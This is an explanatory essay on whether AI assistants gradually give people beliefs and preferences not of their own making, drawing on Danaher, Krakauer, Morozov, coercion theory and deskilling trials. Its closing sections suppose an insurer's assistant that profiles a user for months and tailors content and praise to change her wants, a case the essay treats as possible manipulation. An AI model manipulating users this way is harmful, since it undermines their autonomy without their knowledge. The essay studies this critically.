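# How AI systems can gradually give people beliefs and preferences that are not of their own making

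## What is the worry, and what does it mean for a choice to be independent?

Many people now let software pick what they read, suggest what they eat and help them put their opinions into words. Philosophers who study personal autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life, have asked whether such help can slowly change what people believe and want, until these are no longer properly their own. Such gradual influence consists of many small, personalised effects, none decisive alone.

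Marta, an imaginary schoolteacher, has followed an AI assistant's suggestions for a year. She cooks from its weekly meal plan, reads the articles it puts at the top of her screen and asks it to explain the news. She now reads short histories instead of long novels, and she eats almost no meat. A year ago she had no view on whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre, but now she is firmly in favour. Nobody threatened or lied to her, she could have ignored any of the suggestions, and she likes her life. It is hard to say what, if anything, has gone wrong.

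Several kinds of system could play a part in such a year. A recommender system predicts what a user will respond to and uses that prediction to select or rank content, as on the front page of a video site. A chatbot with memory answers questions and keeps details from earlier conversations, so its advice about Tuesday's dinner can draw on what Marta typed about her health in March. A writing assistant suggests words, sentences or whole drafts while she writes. The recommender affects what she sees, the chatbot affects how she hears it explained, and the writing assistant affects how she explains it to others.

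In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher examined critics' objections to AI assistants, which he defined broadly as any program that can take a goal ("find me the best restaurant in my local area") and select among options to meet it. According to one objection, autonomy and responsibility are essential for meaning, happiness and self-fulfilment, so widespread use of AI assistance undermines all three because it undermines autonomy and responsibility. Danaher granted the first premise and asked how an assistant could undermine autonomy and responsibility.

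Danaher described two threats. First, AI can cut the link between what people choose and what happens around them. His example is a man who proudly tells his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it; the man can take credit for little beyond buying the robot. Second, AI can filter or structure people's choices so that they act on reasons or beliefs that are not necessarily their own. Marta faces the second threat. She does her own cooking and reading, but it has become unclear where her reasons come from. Danaher thought this threat was harder to assess because the assistants of 2018 mostly replaced mental effort and left the action to users, who still chose, though from options the software supplied.

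He states the worry most sharply in his reading of two critics, the complexity scientist David Krakauer and the technology writer Evgeny Morozov. He wrote that they seemed to worry that an AI would gradually nudge its user into "preferences and beliefs about the world that are not of your own making". The complaint is about where beliefs and preferences come from, so it would apply even to a true belief or a healthy diet acquired this way.

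### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is about how things are, and it can be true or false. If Marta believes that a road charge would shorten bus journeys, she could look for evidence in cities that have tried one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference, by contrast, as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". If Marta now prefers short histories to long novels, no similar evidence will show that she is mistaken, and when she asks herself whether the change was for the better, she judges by the tastes she has now.

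In practice, changes in belief and changes in preference are hard to tell apart. Marta may have given up meat because she learned something about livestock farming and already cared about animals. Or meat may simply have stopped appealing to her after fifty weeks of meal plans without it. Her shopping basket would look the same either way. Autonomy covers both kinds of change, at least on the account in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021), which includes beliefs, deliberation, values and desires, as well as particular actions, among the things over which a person can exercise self-rule.

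Preferences also differ in depth. Wanting noodles tonight is a passing want. Caring about animals is a value, because it lasts for years, guides many separate choices, and is something Marta would mention if asked to explain herself. People also have preferences about their own preferences. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of what a person is on this fact. His best-known example, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is an unwilling addict who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. Another addict may feel the same conflict but not care which desire wins. Frankfurt called such a person a wanton.

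Marta might click on celebrity gossip every evening while wishing she wanted to read something harder. If an assistant serves her the gossip, she can feel the conflict and complain about it. But if the wish fades, the conflict disappears, and with it the most obvious sign that anything has happened to her. Her contentment at the end of the year is therefore weak evidence that her preferences haven't been changed.

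### Raz's three conditions

To assess whether assistants threaten autonomy, Danaher uses the account of autonomy in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The philosopher Arudra Burra explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016) that Raz's ideal is a person who is "part author of his own life". He is only part author because other people and circumstances also shape his life. Danaher condenses the requirements for autonomy into three conditions: rationality, optionality and independence.

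Rationality requires that the choice rest on a rationale the person can understand. A man who sells his savings fund because an app flashed red, but can't explain why that mattered, doesn't meet this requirement. Raz's own version, in Burra's summary, concerns the person choosing, who needs rational competence, the ability to plan and a degree of self-awareness. Someone using software can meet Raz's version but not the first if she has all these abilities but acts on advice whose grounds she cannot see.

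Optionality means that a person has an adequate range of valuable options. Raz's examples of people who lack it are a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman, who can think only about how to stay alive. More options do not guarantee a better range. Raz also required enough variety for people to exercise the capacities they have an innate drive to use. The philosopher Steven Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that an extra option can even set a person back, because it may entice them down a path that they had decided beforehand they did not want to take. His extreme example is the chance to hear the Sirens sing.

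A choice is independent when it is free from coercion and manipulation. When someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the threat subjects him to another person's will, and on Raz's view it also leaves him without adequate options. Manipulation can subject someone to another's will without taking away options. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Raz wrote that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but perverts the way he reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. Wall describes a pure case, in which somebody controls the surroundings of a man with exemplary psychological capacities to steer how he uses them. The man can reason well and still be subject to another person's will, so we could not tell whether Marta is in his position by counting her options.

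### Which condition does an assistant threaten?

Danaher judged that using AI assistants leaves rationality mostly intact. Machine-learning systems are often opaque, so users cannot tell why they made a particular suggestion, and someone who always followed a single recommendation without understanding it might well fail the rationality condition. But most assistants offer several suggestions, which the user still has to weigh. Even when there is only one, Danaher argued, the user understands her own reasons for deferring to the assistant. He saw a serious problem only where deference becomes completely automatic.

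That defence relies on the decision to defer, which may not justify deference indefinitely. Wall distinguishes two ideas of an autonomous life. In one, a person need only have autonomously chosen the life she leads, while in the other she must keep making her own decisions as she lives it. Wall adopts the second, partly because a person can freely choose a life that deprives her of most of her later autonomy. By that standard, Marta's sensible decision to install an assistant last January is not enough to make what she came to think in November her own.

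Chatbots make it even harder to judge whether a choice is independent. An assistant that only ranks restaurants gives its user no reasons, so she has to find her own. A chatbot will explain at length why a road charge makes sense, and Marta can repeat the explanation and defend it. She then has a comprehensible rationale, as the condition requires, but it came from the same chatbot that made the suggestion.

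Danaher was more positive about optionality, which he thought assistants might improve. There are more books, films and songs than anyone could examine, and the psychologist Barry Schwartz had argued that too many options leave people stuck and prone to regret. Danaher noted that the evidence for this effect is mixed and that people can protect themselves with simple rules for discarding options, but applying those rules takes effort, which an assistant can spare them. He added that filtering by what the software has learned about a user's preferences can bring her choices into line with her higher-order preferences. This last claim is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the preferences stay fixed while the software sorts the options. If the sorting also changes them, a good fit between Marta's preferences and the assistant's selections at the end of the year could mean that the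 assistant adapted to Marta or that Marta adapted to the assistant.

He called independence probably the most challenging condition. He thought AI assistants were unlikely to coerce people openly, and that such coercion would be easy to recognise. He took seriously influence too mild to count as a threat, but insisted on keeping it in perspective because, in his view, nobody's preferences are wholly of their own making. He reached no definite answer on whether AI assistance threatens autonomy. His conclusions rest on conceptual argument, and he offered no measurements of how much assistants change people's preferences.

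Raz's idea of independence is also hard to apply to AI because it concerns relations between people. On his view, as Burra reports it, deliberate interference always invades a person's autonomy, while natural conditions that leave someone with the same choices need not. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that his account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated. So it is unclear whose will Marta is subject to when an assistant shapes her tastes. Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that AI systems are moral agents, and place the duties on the people who design and use them. Raz's account applies well to a company that tunes its assistant to make customers want its own products, but badly to a drift in Marta's tastes that nobody intended, even if the result is the same.

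### Authenticity and agency

The problem can be stated more broadly in terms of autonomy, which *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) describes as the effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense one's own. On this account, autonomy has two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values are really her own and not the result of manipulative or distorting external influences. Agency requires that she can act on them, which in turn requires meaningful options.

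AI can damage a person's agency without affecting her authenticity, and vice versa. A biased algorithm that denies a patient health care reduces her agency but leaves her values unchanged. So does mass surveillance that keeps a dissident at home. Prunkl lists manipulation, deception, and people's adaptation of their preferences to the options they have as threats to authenticity. The two kinds of harm need different remedies. Ensuring that the passenger in a driverless car can overrule it, for example, does not protect her from fraudulent manipulation online.

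Marta's agency is intact, since she can buy a steak, reread *Middlemarch* or campaign against the road charge whenever she likes. The worry Danaher described is about her authenticity. Prunkl's definition includes influences that distort as well as those that manipulate, so it can cover a drift that no one planned. But including distortion raises the harder question of what counts as distortion, because teachers, friends and good books also change what people want.

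The two dimensions can still affect each other over time. Prunkl counts it as damage to agency when people routinely outsource decisions and lose the ability to make them. But a person who has lost the habit of choosing is also less able to notice that her tastes have changed. Danaher similarly warned that people who grow comfortable letting an assistant do the work of choosing may come to trust it more, and that someone can then abuse that trust.

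## What did Krakauer and Morozov warn of?

The phrase "not of your own making" is Danaher's, and the two critics he had in mind were Krakauer and Morozov. Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had written a short essay about tools that weaken their users' thinking. Morozov had written a longer one about privacy and democracy in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. Neither essay is mainly about preferences. Compared with the worry Danaher described, Krakauer's is easier to test and Morozov's is harder to fix.

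### Abacuses and calculators

In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Krakauer argued that fear of a future superintelligence was distracting people from a slower process that began long ago. People have always used objects to help them think. In the fourteenth century Chaucer wrote his son a manual for the astrolabe, an instrument for identifying stars and planets, and sailors took astrolabes to sea in place of libraries and mathematicians. The design researcher Donald Norman called such objects cognitive artifacts. Krakauer wrote that they help people store information, search through possibilities, or calculate.

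Krakauer sorted cognitive artifacts, the tools people use to think, by what happens when they are taken away. He called some complementary, because they train an ability that remains when the tool is gone. An expert abacus user can put the abacus aside and work with a mental model of it, and cartographers memorise their maps. Competitive artifacts also make people more capable, but only while they have them. His examples are the mechanical calculator, satellite navigation and the machine-learning systems behind apps. Without them, he wrote, "we are no better than when we started". He compared complementary artifacts to teachers and coaches, and competitive ones to serfs.

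Taken literally, this is a mild complaint. Someone who is no better at long division than when she bought her calculator has missed some practice, but she hasn't lost any skill. Krakauer also made a stronger claim, that competitive artifacts threaten to diminish people's own intelligence, but he offered no measurements for it in 2016.

### From the calculator to the lotus

He wrote that he feared an "aggressive App" that diminishes autonomy, not HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A navigation app takes over its user's sense of direction, and a health tracker takes over her choice of what to order from a menu. He also said that recommender systems weaken people's ability to explore options and exercise judgement.

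That last step, from arithmetic to choosing a novel, is bigger than it looks. A calculator and a person with a pencil are working towards the same answer, which anyone can check. There is no such check on which novel Marta should read next, and she finds out what she likes partly by choosing. If she stops choosing, she loses practice at a skill and also some of the occasions on which her tastes would have formed, two losses that Krakauer did not separate.

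In *App Intelligence*, a short recorded talk, he took the idea further. Many people, he said, already choose a book, a film or a restaurant on an app's recommendation instead of reasoning from experience, so the "little bit of free will" they used to exercise there "has evaporated". He then imagined a voter app, where you would enter your income, preferences and ideals and get back the name of the candidate to vote for. An eater app would use your step count, tastes and illnesses to pick your dinner. Once there were reader and listener apps too, he said, people would soon have almost nothing left to use their intelligence on.

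Krakauer thought the voter app would clearly improve on present practice, since people vote based on a candidate's hair or way of speaking. The app would start from the voter's own preferences and ideals, as the eater app would from the diner's tastes. In both examples, the software gets people what they already want, and the loss is that they didn't work out for themselves how to get it. Danaher reads him in nearly the opposite way. Krakauer's remark about free will also deserves less weight, because a reader who bought whatever a newspaper critic praised in 1990 wasn't reasoning from personal experience either, although critics didn't choose her meals.

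Krakauer discussed changed wants only at the end of the Nautilus essay, through a story from the *Odyssey*. Some of Odysseus's sailors go ashore and eat the sweet lotus, after which they "left off caring about home" and don't even want to go back and report. Odysseus forces them, weeping, back to the ships and hurries the others aboard before they can taste it. Krakauer compared the recommender system to the lotus. He predicted that without the good sense of Odysseus, people would meet "the pathetic death of the Lotus Eaters" rather than the machine war of the *Terminator* films.

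But the sailors lose their wish to get home. They can still row, and as far as we know they judge wind and tide as well as ever. The image therefore illustrates a different harm from the one Krakauer had been describing, and he did not explain how the harm he described would lead to this one. One possible link is that a person who seldom compares options may not notice when they narrow, and may come to want only what is in front of her. That is a plausible guess about psychology, but it needs evidence.

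### Does the distinction hold up?

Danaher first answered Krakauer in a 2016 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He found the distinction useful but too simple, and suspected that artifacts lie along a spectrum from those that improve a person's abilities to those that replace them. His best counterexample is his own notepad and pen. He thinks much better with them than without them, and he cannot internalize them as an abacus expert internalizes the beads. By Krakauer's test that makes them look competitive, yet they don't do his thinking for him. Danaher compared the abacus to training wheels and proposed a separate category for tools like the notepad, which a person continues to need and to think with.

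The notepad is a difficult case for Krakauer because his test measures what a person can do after the tool is taken away, but his worry is about who does the thinking while she is using it. Satellite navigation does badly by both standards, so he never had to choose between them.

Danaher's larger objection was that a new tool changes more than one task. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful. Writing did replace some remembering, but it also let people preserve ideas and build on them. In an example from Norman, a to-do list replaces remembering with writing the list, keeping it and looking at it. The novelist R. Scott Bakker, in a reply to Krakauer that Danaher quotes, concluded that the distinction has "no reliable evaluative force" because nobody can foresee how AI will change the conditions in which people think. Danaher only partly agreed.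 He argued that the next invention may not turn out as well as writing did, and that if machines outdo people at every mental task, people may have nothing left to move on to.

In his 2018 paper, Danaher added an example from his own life. His bank's software sorts his spending into categories and suggests a budget. He no longer tries to keep a mental tally, so he is probably getting worse at it, but he saves more money every month. That loss is hard to regret. Whether a competitive tool harms someone depends on whether the ability it weakens was worth keeping, and there is much more reason to keep the ability to judge what is worth wanting than the ability to budget.

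According to the summary of his interview for the podcast The Generalist, *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), Krakauer still classed language models as competitive and considered the atrophy of people's mental abilities a greater threat than the existential risks others discuss. The following July, Krakauer (2026) replaced this simple classification with a mathematical model in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*.

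The model tracks two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, written here as c, is how well a person performs when someone takes the tool away. Reliance, x, is the share of the steps in a task that she hands over to it. Competence changes over time as follows:

dc/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc

The first term on the right-hand side is learning, which has rate r. It grows with the share of steps she does herself, 1 − x, and stops when her competence reaches τ. Krakauer calls τ the tool's transparency, meaning the fraction of its workings that a user could rebuild in her head. It is close to 1 for a map and low for satellite navigation, whose calculations the user cannot see. The second term is decay, which has rate μ and grows with the share of steps she hands over. A second equation describes reliance, which rises when the tool is easily available and her competence has dropped below a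 threshold.

Low competence encourages reliance, which lowers competence further, so the same tool can leave one person skilled and another dependent. When the tool's availability is 0.6 of the maximum, Krakauer's equations have one stable outcome with competence at 0.99 and another with competence at 0.19, where the user hands over nearly four-fifths of the steps. The user's initial skill determines which outcome she reaches. With a fully transparent tool, someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent once availability passes about 0.38, while a well-trained person does so only past about 0.87. Lost skill returns only if availability then falls a long way. If the tool is opaque enough, earlier training does not protect the user, however extensive it was.

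Krakauer places language models twice on his map of tools, as complementary when users reconstruct and verify the output, and as competitive when they accept it uncritically. In doing so, he concedes a good part of Danaher's point, since the same program can be either kind of tool. His exact figures deserve little weight because they follow from parameters he set, and he collected no new data. He also acknowledges that his model's central feature, the existence of two stable states, has only correlational support so far.

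### What the evidence on skills shows

The evidence that skills decay is fairly good for older tools. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skills that people had stopped using fell by about 1.4 standard deviations over a year, with mental skills fading faster than physical ones. He also cites a three-year study of habitual users of satellite navigation, which found that spatial memory declined more in people who used it more. The heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction.

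*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of randomised trials so far for AI. The trials tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the first experiment, each participant worked through fifteen fraction problems. One group had an assistant running on GPT-5 for the first twelve. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The group then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% on average and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

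The researchers pointed out a flaw in this experiment. They had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant could pass that test by copying from the assistant. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The effect was modest, though it appeared after only 15 minutes.

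How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mostly taken answers from it, and they later solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them could explain this, but other work has similar findings. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance depended more on how much independent reasoning people had kept up than on how often they had asked for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI help lowered pupils' later unaided scores, while a tutor program that guided them step by step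 largely removed the harm.

These findings mostly fit Krakauer's distinction between output that people verify and output that they accept. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that restricting an assistant to guidance can prevent losses of skill, but that researchers have not yet shown that it leaves people better at the task than those who practised without AI. Careful use of a chatbot has so far mainly kept people from falling behind, whereas an abacus gives its user a new way of calculating.

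The trials also don't show whether AI makes an established skill decay. The comparison group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment had just practised on eleven problems, so the people who copied answers may simply have missed that practice. That would fit Krakauer's milder claim of 2016. The best-known evidence for decay comes from a colonoscopy study published in 2025. Experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. The study justifies further research but doesn't support a general conclusion about experts.

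None of these studies measured what people wanted or valued. The skip rate comes nearest, because skipping a problem when wrong answers carry no penalty suggests little desire to continue. But these participants had lost a helpful tool minutes earlier, in a task that paid about three dollars, and nobody checked whether their patience had returned the next morning. Skills and preferences can also change separately. The doctors presumably wanted to find adenomas as much as ever, and Marta could pass any test of her ability to choose a book and still have drifted from novels to histories. Findings about skill are therefore relevant to Krakauer's claim that people lose their judgement, but they give almost no support to the idea that people acquire wants that aren't theirs.

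### Morozov's barbed wire

Morozov approached the problem through politics in *The Real Privacy Problem* (2013), an essay for MIT Technology Review. He built his argument on a 1985 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania Law School by Spiros Simitis, then the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse.

Simitis had noticed three trends. First, employers, tax offices, hospitals and banks were all processing personal data by computer, so privacy had become a problem for everyone and not just an unlucky few. Second, new devices such as smart cards could record a person's activities in minute detail, and people were starting to see this as normal. Third, institutions could use the records to hold people to the standard of a model patient, consumer, taxpayer, employee or citizen, through what Simitis called "long-term strategies of manipulation intended to mold and adjust individual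 conduct". Insurers and the police stood to gain a great deal, while citizens would face more and more automated decisions without knowing how the algorithms worked.

Morozov thought that smartphones were bringing this about. He took the term "algorithmic regulation" from the publisher Tim O'Reilly and used it for a way of governing in which institutions constantly collect data and correct people's behaviour as it happens. For example, a man's phone alerts him when he is about to do something unhealthy. He doesn't need to know why it is unhealthy, because the software has worked that out. He may well lose weight, but the authorities have dealt with obesity without having to explain or justify anything to citizens, and citizens have not debated the causes of obesity. Instead, each person gets nudges based on what the institution knows about him, which steer his behaviour without forbidding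 anything.

Marta's city could handle its traffic the same way. It could drop the debate about a road charge and have each driver's phone suggest the bus when he was most likely to take it. The centre might be just as quiet, but nobody would have to defend the policy in public, and people who would have opposed it would have no occasion to object.

Morozov calls the result "invisible barbed wire". It confines people to a space that may look quiet and enticing but is "not of our own choosing", and they cannot rebuild or expand it. They don't see the wire because they believe they can go anywhere, and it grows denser as they reveal more about themselves. The prompts are tailored to each person but apply uniform standards, so an insurer that learns each patient's particular weaknesses can use them to bring every patient closer to the same model.

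He insisted that there was "no one to blame", and he cleared Google, the former US vice-president Dick Cheney and the National Security Agency by name. He wrote that the wire is a product of modern capitalism, bureaucratic government and risk management, all strengthened by automated data processing. His essay also discusses tax offices, advertisers and enthusiasts for nudging in government. Someone is responsible for each separate aim, such as reducing insurance claims or tax cheating, but nobody intended the combined effect of the measures.

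Danaher quoted the passage about the wire but stopped one sentence before the remark about blame. He then argued that the public can more easily find out who is responsible for abuses if a few well-known companies control the technology, and gave the example of the scandal over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica's attempts to influence American voters. This is a fair reply to someone who suspects a culprit, but it doesn't address Morozov's view that there was none.

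In Morozov's account, democracy suffers. He valued privacy as a means to democracy, because people need some protection from being adjusted by institutions if they are to work out what they think of those institutions. So he did not think individual control over data would help. The technologist Jaron Lanier had proposed that people sell their data, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had imagined an "electronic butler" that would bargain with websites on its owner's behalf. Even if both schemes worked perfectly, users would be paid but institutions would still have their data, now by consent, and would keep using it to steer them.

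One person's consent also affects others. If enough healthy people send an insurer their fitness data for a discount, those who refuse begin to look as if they have something to hide, and they pay more. Marta could not protect herself from that by changing the settings on her phone. Simitis did not think everyone should withhold everything, since citizens need information about their society to debate it and sometimes to dismiss the people in charge. Morozov's proposals were political, and included refusing to self-track.

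The insurance example is the easiest part of the essay to test, because researchers can compare premiums. Morozov gave no comparable evidence for his broader claim that people are gradually losing their ability to reason and debate. That claim is harder to test because the wire is invisible, so someone inside it and someone who is free would both report that they can go where they like.

### Three different losses

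Krakauer, Morozov and Danaher would each ask Marta a different question. Krakauer would ask whether she could still choose a book if the assistant broke down. Morozov would ask how a road charge had become something that software explains to citizens one at a time. Danaher would ask where her new liking for short histories came from. They agree that this kind of influence works through small conveniences that she welcomes and could refuse, so none of them would be reassured to hear that she is happy.

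Their worries apply in different cases. If the assistant learned Marta's tastes exactly and never altered them, the worry Danaher described would disappear. Krakauer's would be at its most serious, because Marta would never have a reason to choose unaided, and Morozov would still object if her shopping data reached her insurer. If she instead argued with the assistant every evening, checked its claims and became a sharper thinker, but ended the year with new political convictions, Krakauer would call that complementary use. Whether those convictions were her own would still be an open question.

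Danaher also moved Morozov's argument to a different setting. Morozov's essay is about democratic participation, privacy and public accountability. Danaher's paper expressly leaves these aside and discusses people's private use of assistants, so a complaint about how a society governs itself becomes one about how assistants affect their users.

Krakauer has since come closer to Danaher's version. In the 2026 paper, a person can hand over policy, which includes the choice of a goal, as well as memory and calculation. If she is unsure what to aim for, and the tool is better than she is at deciding that and at least as good at everything else, then in the paper's model the tool chooses the goal, because the task gets done soonest that way. The person becomes the tool's instrument. Krakauer calls this "agentic reversal" and considers it very hard to undo, because to take the role back she would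 have to learn a model far too large to hold in her head.

This argument assumes that a right goal exists and that the tool can find it faster. That fits a patient who wants to get well and doesn't know which treatment to pursue, but not someone wondering whether to have children, because there is no right goal to find until she has made up her mind. Krakauer also describes a person who has stopped setting goals, whereas Marta still sets hers but bases them on wants that are in doubt.

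Morozov's recent essays deal with wants directly, and they make Danaher's phrase seem less apt. In *The AI We Deserve* (Boston Review, 2024), he describes an app he put together in an afternoon, with ChatGPT writing the code. It composes short stories around the German words he keeps forgetting. The idea came to him while he was using one of the services that the app now combines, though he hadn't planned to build anything. He compares himself to a figure imagined by the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm, a Stone Age wanderer who notices a stone that would make a good spearhead and only then decides to make a spear. Morozov sees nothing wrong with an aim that begins with a tool. He objects that companies charge for every query and treat users as isolated consumers, so that the "apparent increase in human freedom conceals a deeper unfreedom".

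A year later, in *Socialism After AI* (The Ideas Letter, 2025), he extended the point to values. People need values to decide how to govern AI, but they are forming those values partly by using it. He argues that because the technology changes what they can do, how they see themselves and what they desire, they have "no stable vantage point from which to govern". Nobody voted to make conversation with chatbots part of everyday life, and what it will mean for authorship, teaching and intimacy now depends on product teams, terms of service and the improvisations of millions of users.

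This is the closest either critic has come to the worry Danaher attributed to them, but Morozov doesn't conclude that people's values should be kept free of technology. He thinks technology is one of the main places where values form, and he wants cities, schools and cooperatives to be able to try out AI systems of their own and change or abandon them. His complaint in 2013 was likewise that people could not rebuild the space they lived in. On this view, Marta cannot tell from her tastes alone whether anything has gone wrong. She would also have to ask how much say she and other users have in how the assistant works.

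## How does gradual influence differ from threats and other open pressure?

Danaher thought open coercion would be easy to recognise. He imagined, for example, a health assistant that threatens its user with higher insurance premiums if she ignores its recommendations. The same assistant might instead tell her that she is 2,000 steps short of her daily target of 10,000.

Suppose Marta's health insurer gives her such an assistant and sets it to get her walking 10,000 steps a day. Marta would rather take the bus and read. The insurer can try threats, rewards, reasons, reminders, defaults or guilt, or it can spend months changing how she feels about walking. Any of these might get her to walk the same amount, but they would affect her differently.

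### When is a threat coercive?

Marta pays 100 euros a month for her insurance. The assistant displays a notice that she will pay 120 from next month unless she averages 10,000 steps a day. She starts walking and grumbles about it.

Most recent philosophical work on coercion builds on an analysis that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a coercer wants to keep someone from doing something and tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive. She believes him and holds back, partly to avoid that consequence. Marta fits this description, but she would not fit it if she had been about to take up walking anyway, because the threat would then be no part of her reason.

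But an ordinary offer has the same form. The insurer could set its standard price at 120 euros and take 20 off for customers who reach the target. Marta would still pay 100 if she walked and 120 if she didn't. Philosophers tell threats from offers by checking whether refusing would leave her worse off than some baseline. If the baseline is last month's bill, paying 120 euros is worse, so the notice is a threat. If every insurer was about to raise its price to 120 anyway, the baseline is 120 and the same notice is an offer.

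Nozick described the baseline for telling threats from offers as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He illustrated the ambiguity with a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a usual day, but it is a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person, and "threat" is surely the right description. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the victim prefers when the two differ. Michael Gorr wanted the victim's preferences to decide in every case, but then an electricity company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them, because most people would prefer free electricity.

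The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard starting point, proposed a two-part test for coercion. First, a proposal is a threat if it would make the person worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. Second, the threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Danaher cites Wertheimer for the idea of a "pre-existing baseline", but Wertheimer's baseline is a moral one, so it isn't simply what Marta paid last month. By his test, the notice is a threat only if the insurer has no right to charge inactive customers more. Even then, the insurer hasn't coerced Marta if she can easily switch to another company. If it had promised her a fixed price and she was too ill for anyone else to cover her, the notice would be a coercive threat.

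Prices make the choice of baseline especially awkward. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a worse offer. Marta's insurer could defend its notice in the same way. Wertheimer can reply that it depends on what the insurer has a right to charge, but then people have to settle a moral argument about insurance before they can say whether anyone coerced Marta. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, philosophers such as David Zimmerman count avoiding this kind of argument as an advantage of morally neutral accounts. Wertheimer was more flexible than his test suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* report that he recognised several useful baselines and chose among them depending on what was at issue.

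So Danaher was partly right that such cases would be obvious. Marta can't miss the notice, but she may need a lawyer to tell her whether it is coercion.

### Six other ways to get Marta walking

| What the assistant does | What this changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her 20 euros back for reaching the target | The benefit of walking | Offer |
| Explains what walking does for her blood pressure and links to the evidence | Her beliefs, by means she can check | Rational persuasion |
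| Shows at six o'clock that she is 2,000 steps short | What she is attending to | Reminder |
| Opens the map on the walking route instead of the bus | What happens if she does nothing | Default, a kind of nudge |
| Sends a message that she is letting her pupils down by neglecting her health | How she feels about not walking | Guilt trip, usually manipulation |
| Spends eight months finding the stories, pictures and praise that get her outdoors | What she wants | Gradual influence, perhaps manipulation |

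The reward normally leaves Marta no worse off if she ignores it. Combined with a surcharge for people who miss the target, it becomes what philosophers call a "throffer", which is a threat under the baseline test. Zimmerman thought that some pure offers could also coerce. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the employer coerces the islander by preventing the boatbuilding, not by making the offer. By the same reasoning, a discount for walkers would look more coercive if the insurer had first arranged for every policy on the market to require a step counter.

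Reasons can change what Marta wants as thoroughly as any other influence in the table, so such a change is not in itself a sign of improper influence. She might read about blood pressure, decide that she cares about it, and take up walking for the rest of her life. She can tell anyone who asks what convinced her, and she can reconsider if the evidence turns out to be poor.

The reminder and the guilt trip can have exactly the same wording. If Marta chose the target and asked for a prompt at six, "you are 2,000 steps short" is information she wanted. Danaher used the same message as his example of a guilt trip. To classify it, we would need to know whose target it was and what the message was supposed to make her feel.

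In the last row, the influence builds over several months. In January the assistant sends Marta an article about old street names, and she walks a little further than usual to look at one. By March it has data showing that she ignores medical advice but goes out after reading local history, and that praise works better in the evening. It starts calling her "a walker". In May it stops mentioning steps. In September she goes out because she feels like it. Every article has been accurate, and she could have deleted any of the messages.

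### What coercion leaves alone

A threat changes the consequences of a person's options but not how much she likes them, whereas gradual influence changes what she likes. If Marta walks instead of taking the bus only to avoid an insurance surcharge, she goes back to the bus when the insurer drops it. If an AI assistant has instead gradually made her like walking, she still walks after she deletes the assistant.

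Threats can also change what people want. Frankfurt argued that a coercive threat creates a desire to avoid the penalty, which may be powerful enough to move the victim whatever else she wants. But that desire lasts only as long as the threat does. Marta might also come to like walking after a year of doing it to save 20 euros a month. Coercion would then have changed her tastes as a by-product, though she would remember how it had started.

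Marta would also know whom to blame for the insurer's notice. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) call persuasion and coercion "forthright" forms of influence, because the person being influenced usually knows what is happening. A victim of coercion resents the constraints on her. Someone who discovers that she was manipulated feels played, they write, because she realises that she did not understand her own motives. Marta could show the notice to a friend or a regulator. With gradual influence, she has no particular message to show them, and she may never discover that she was manipulated.

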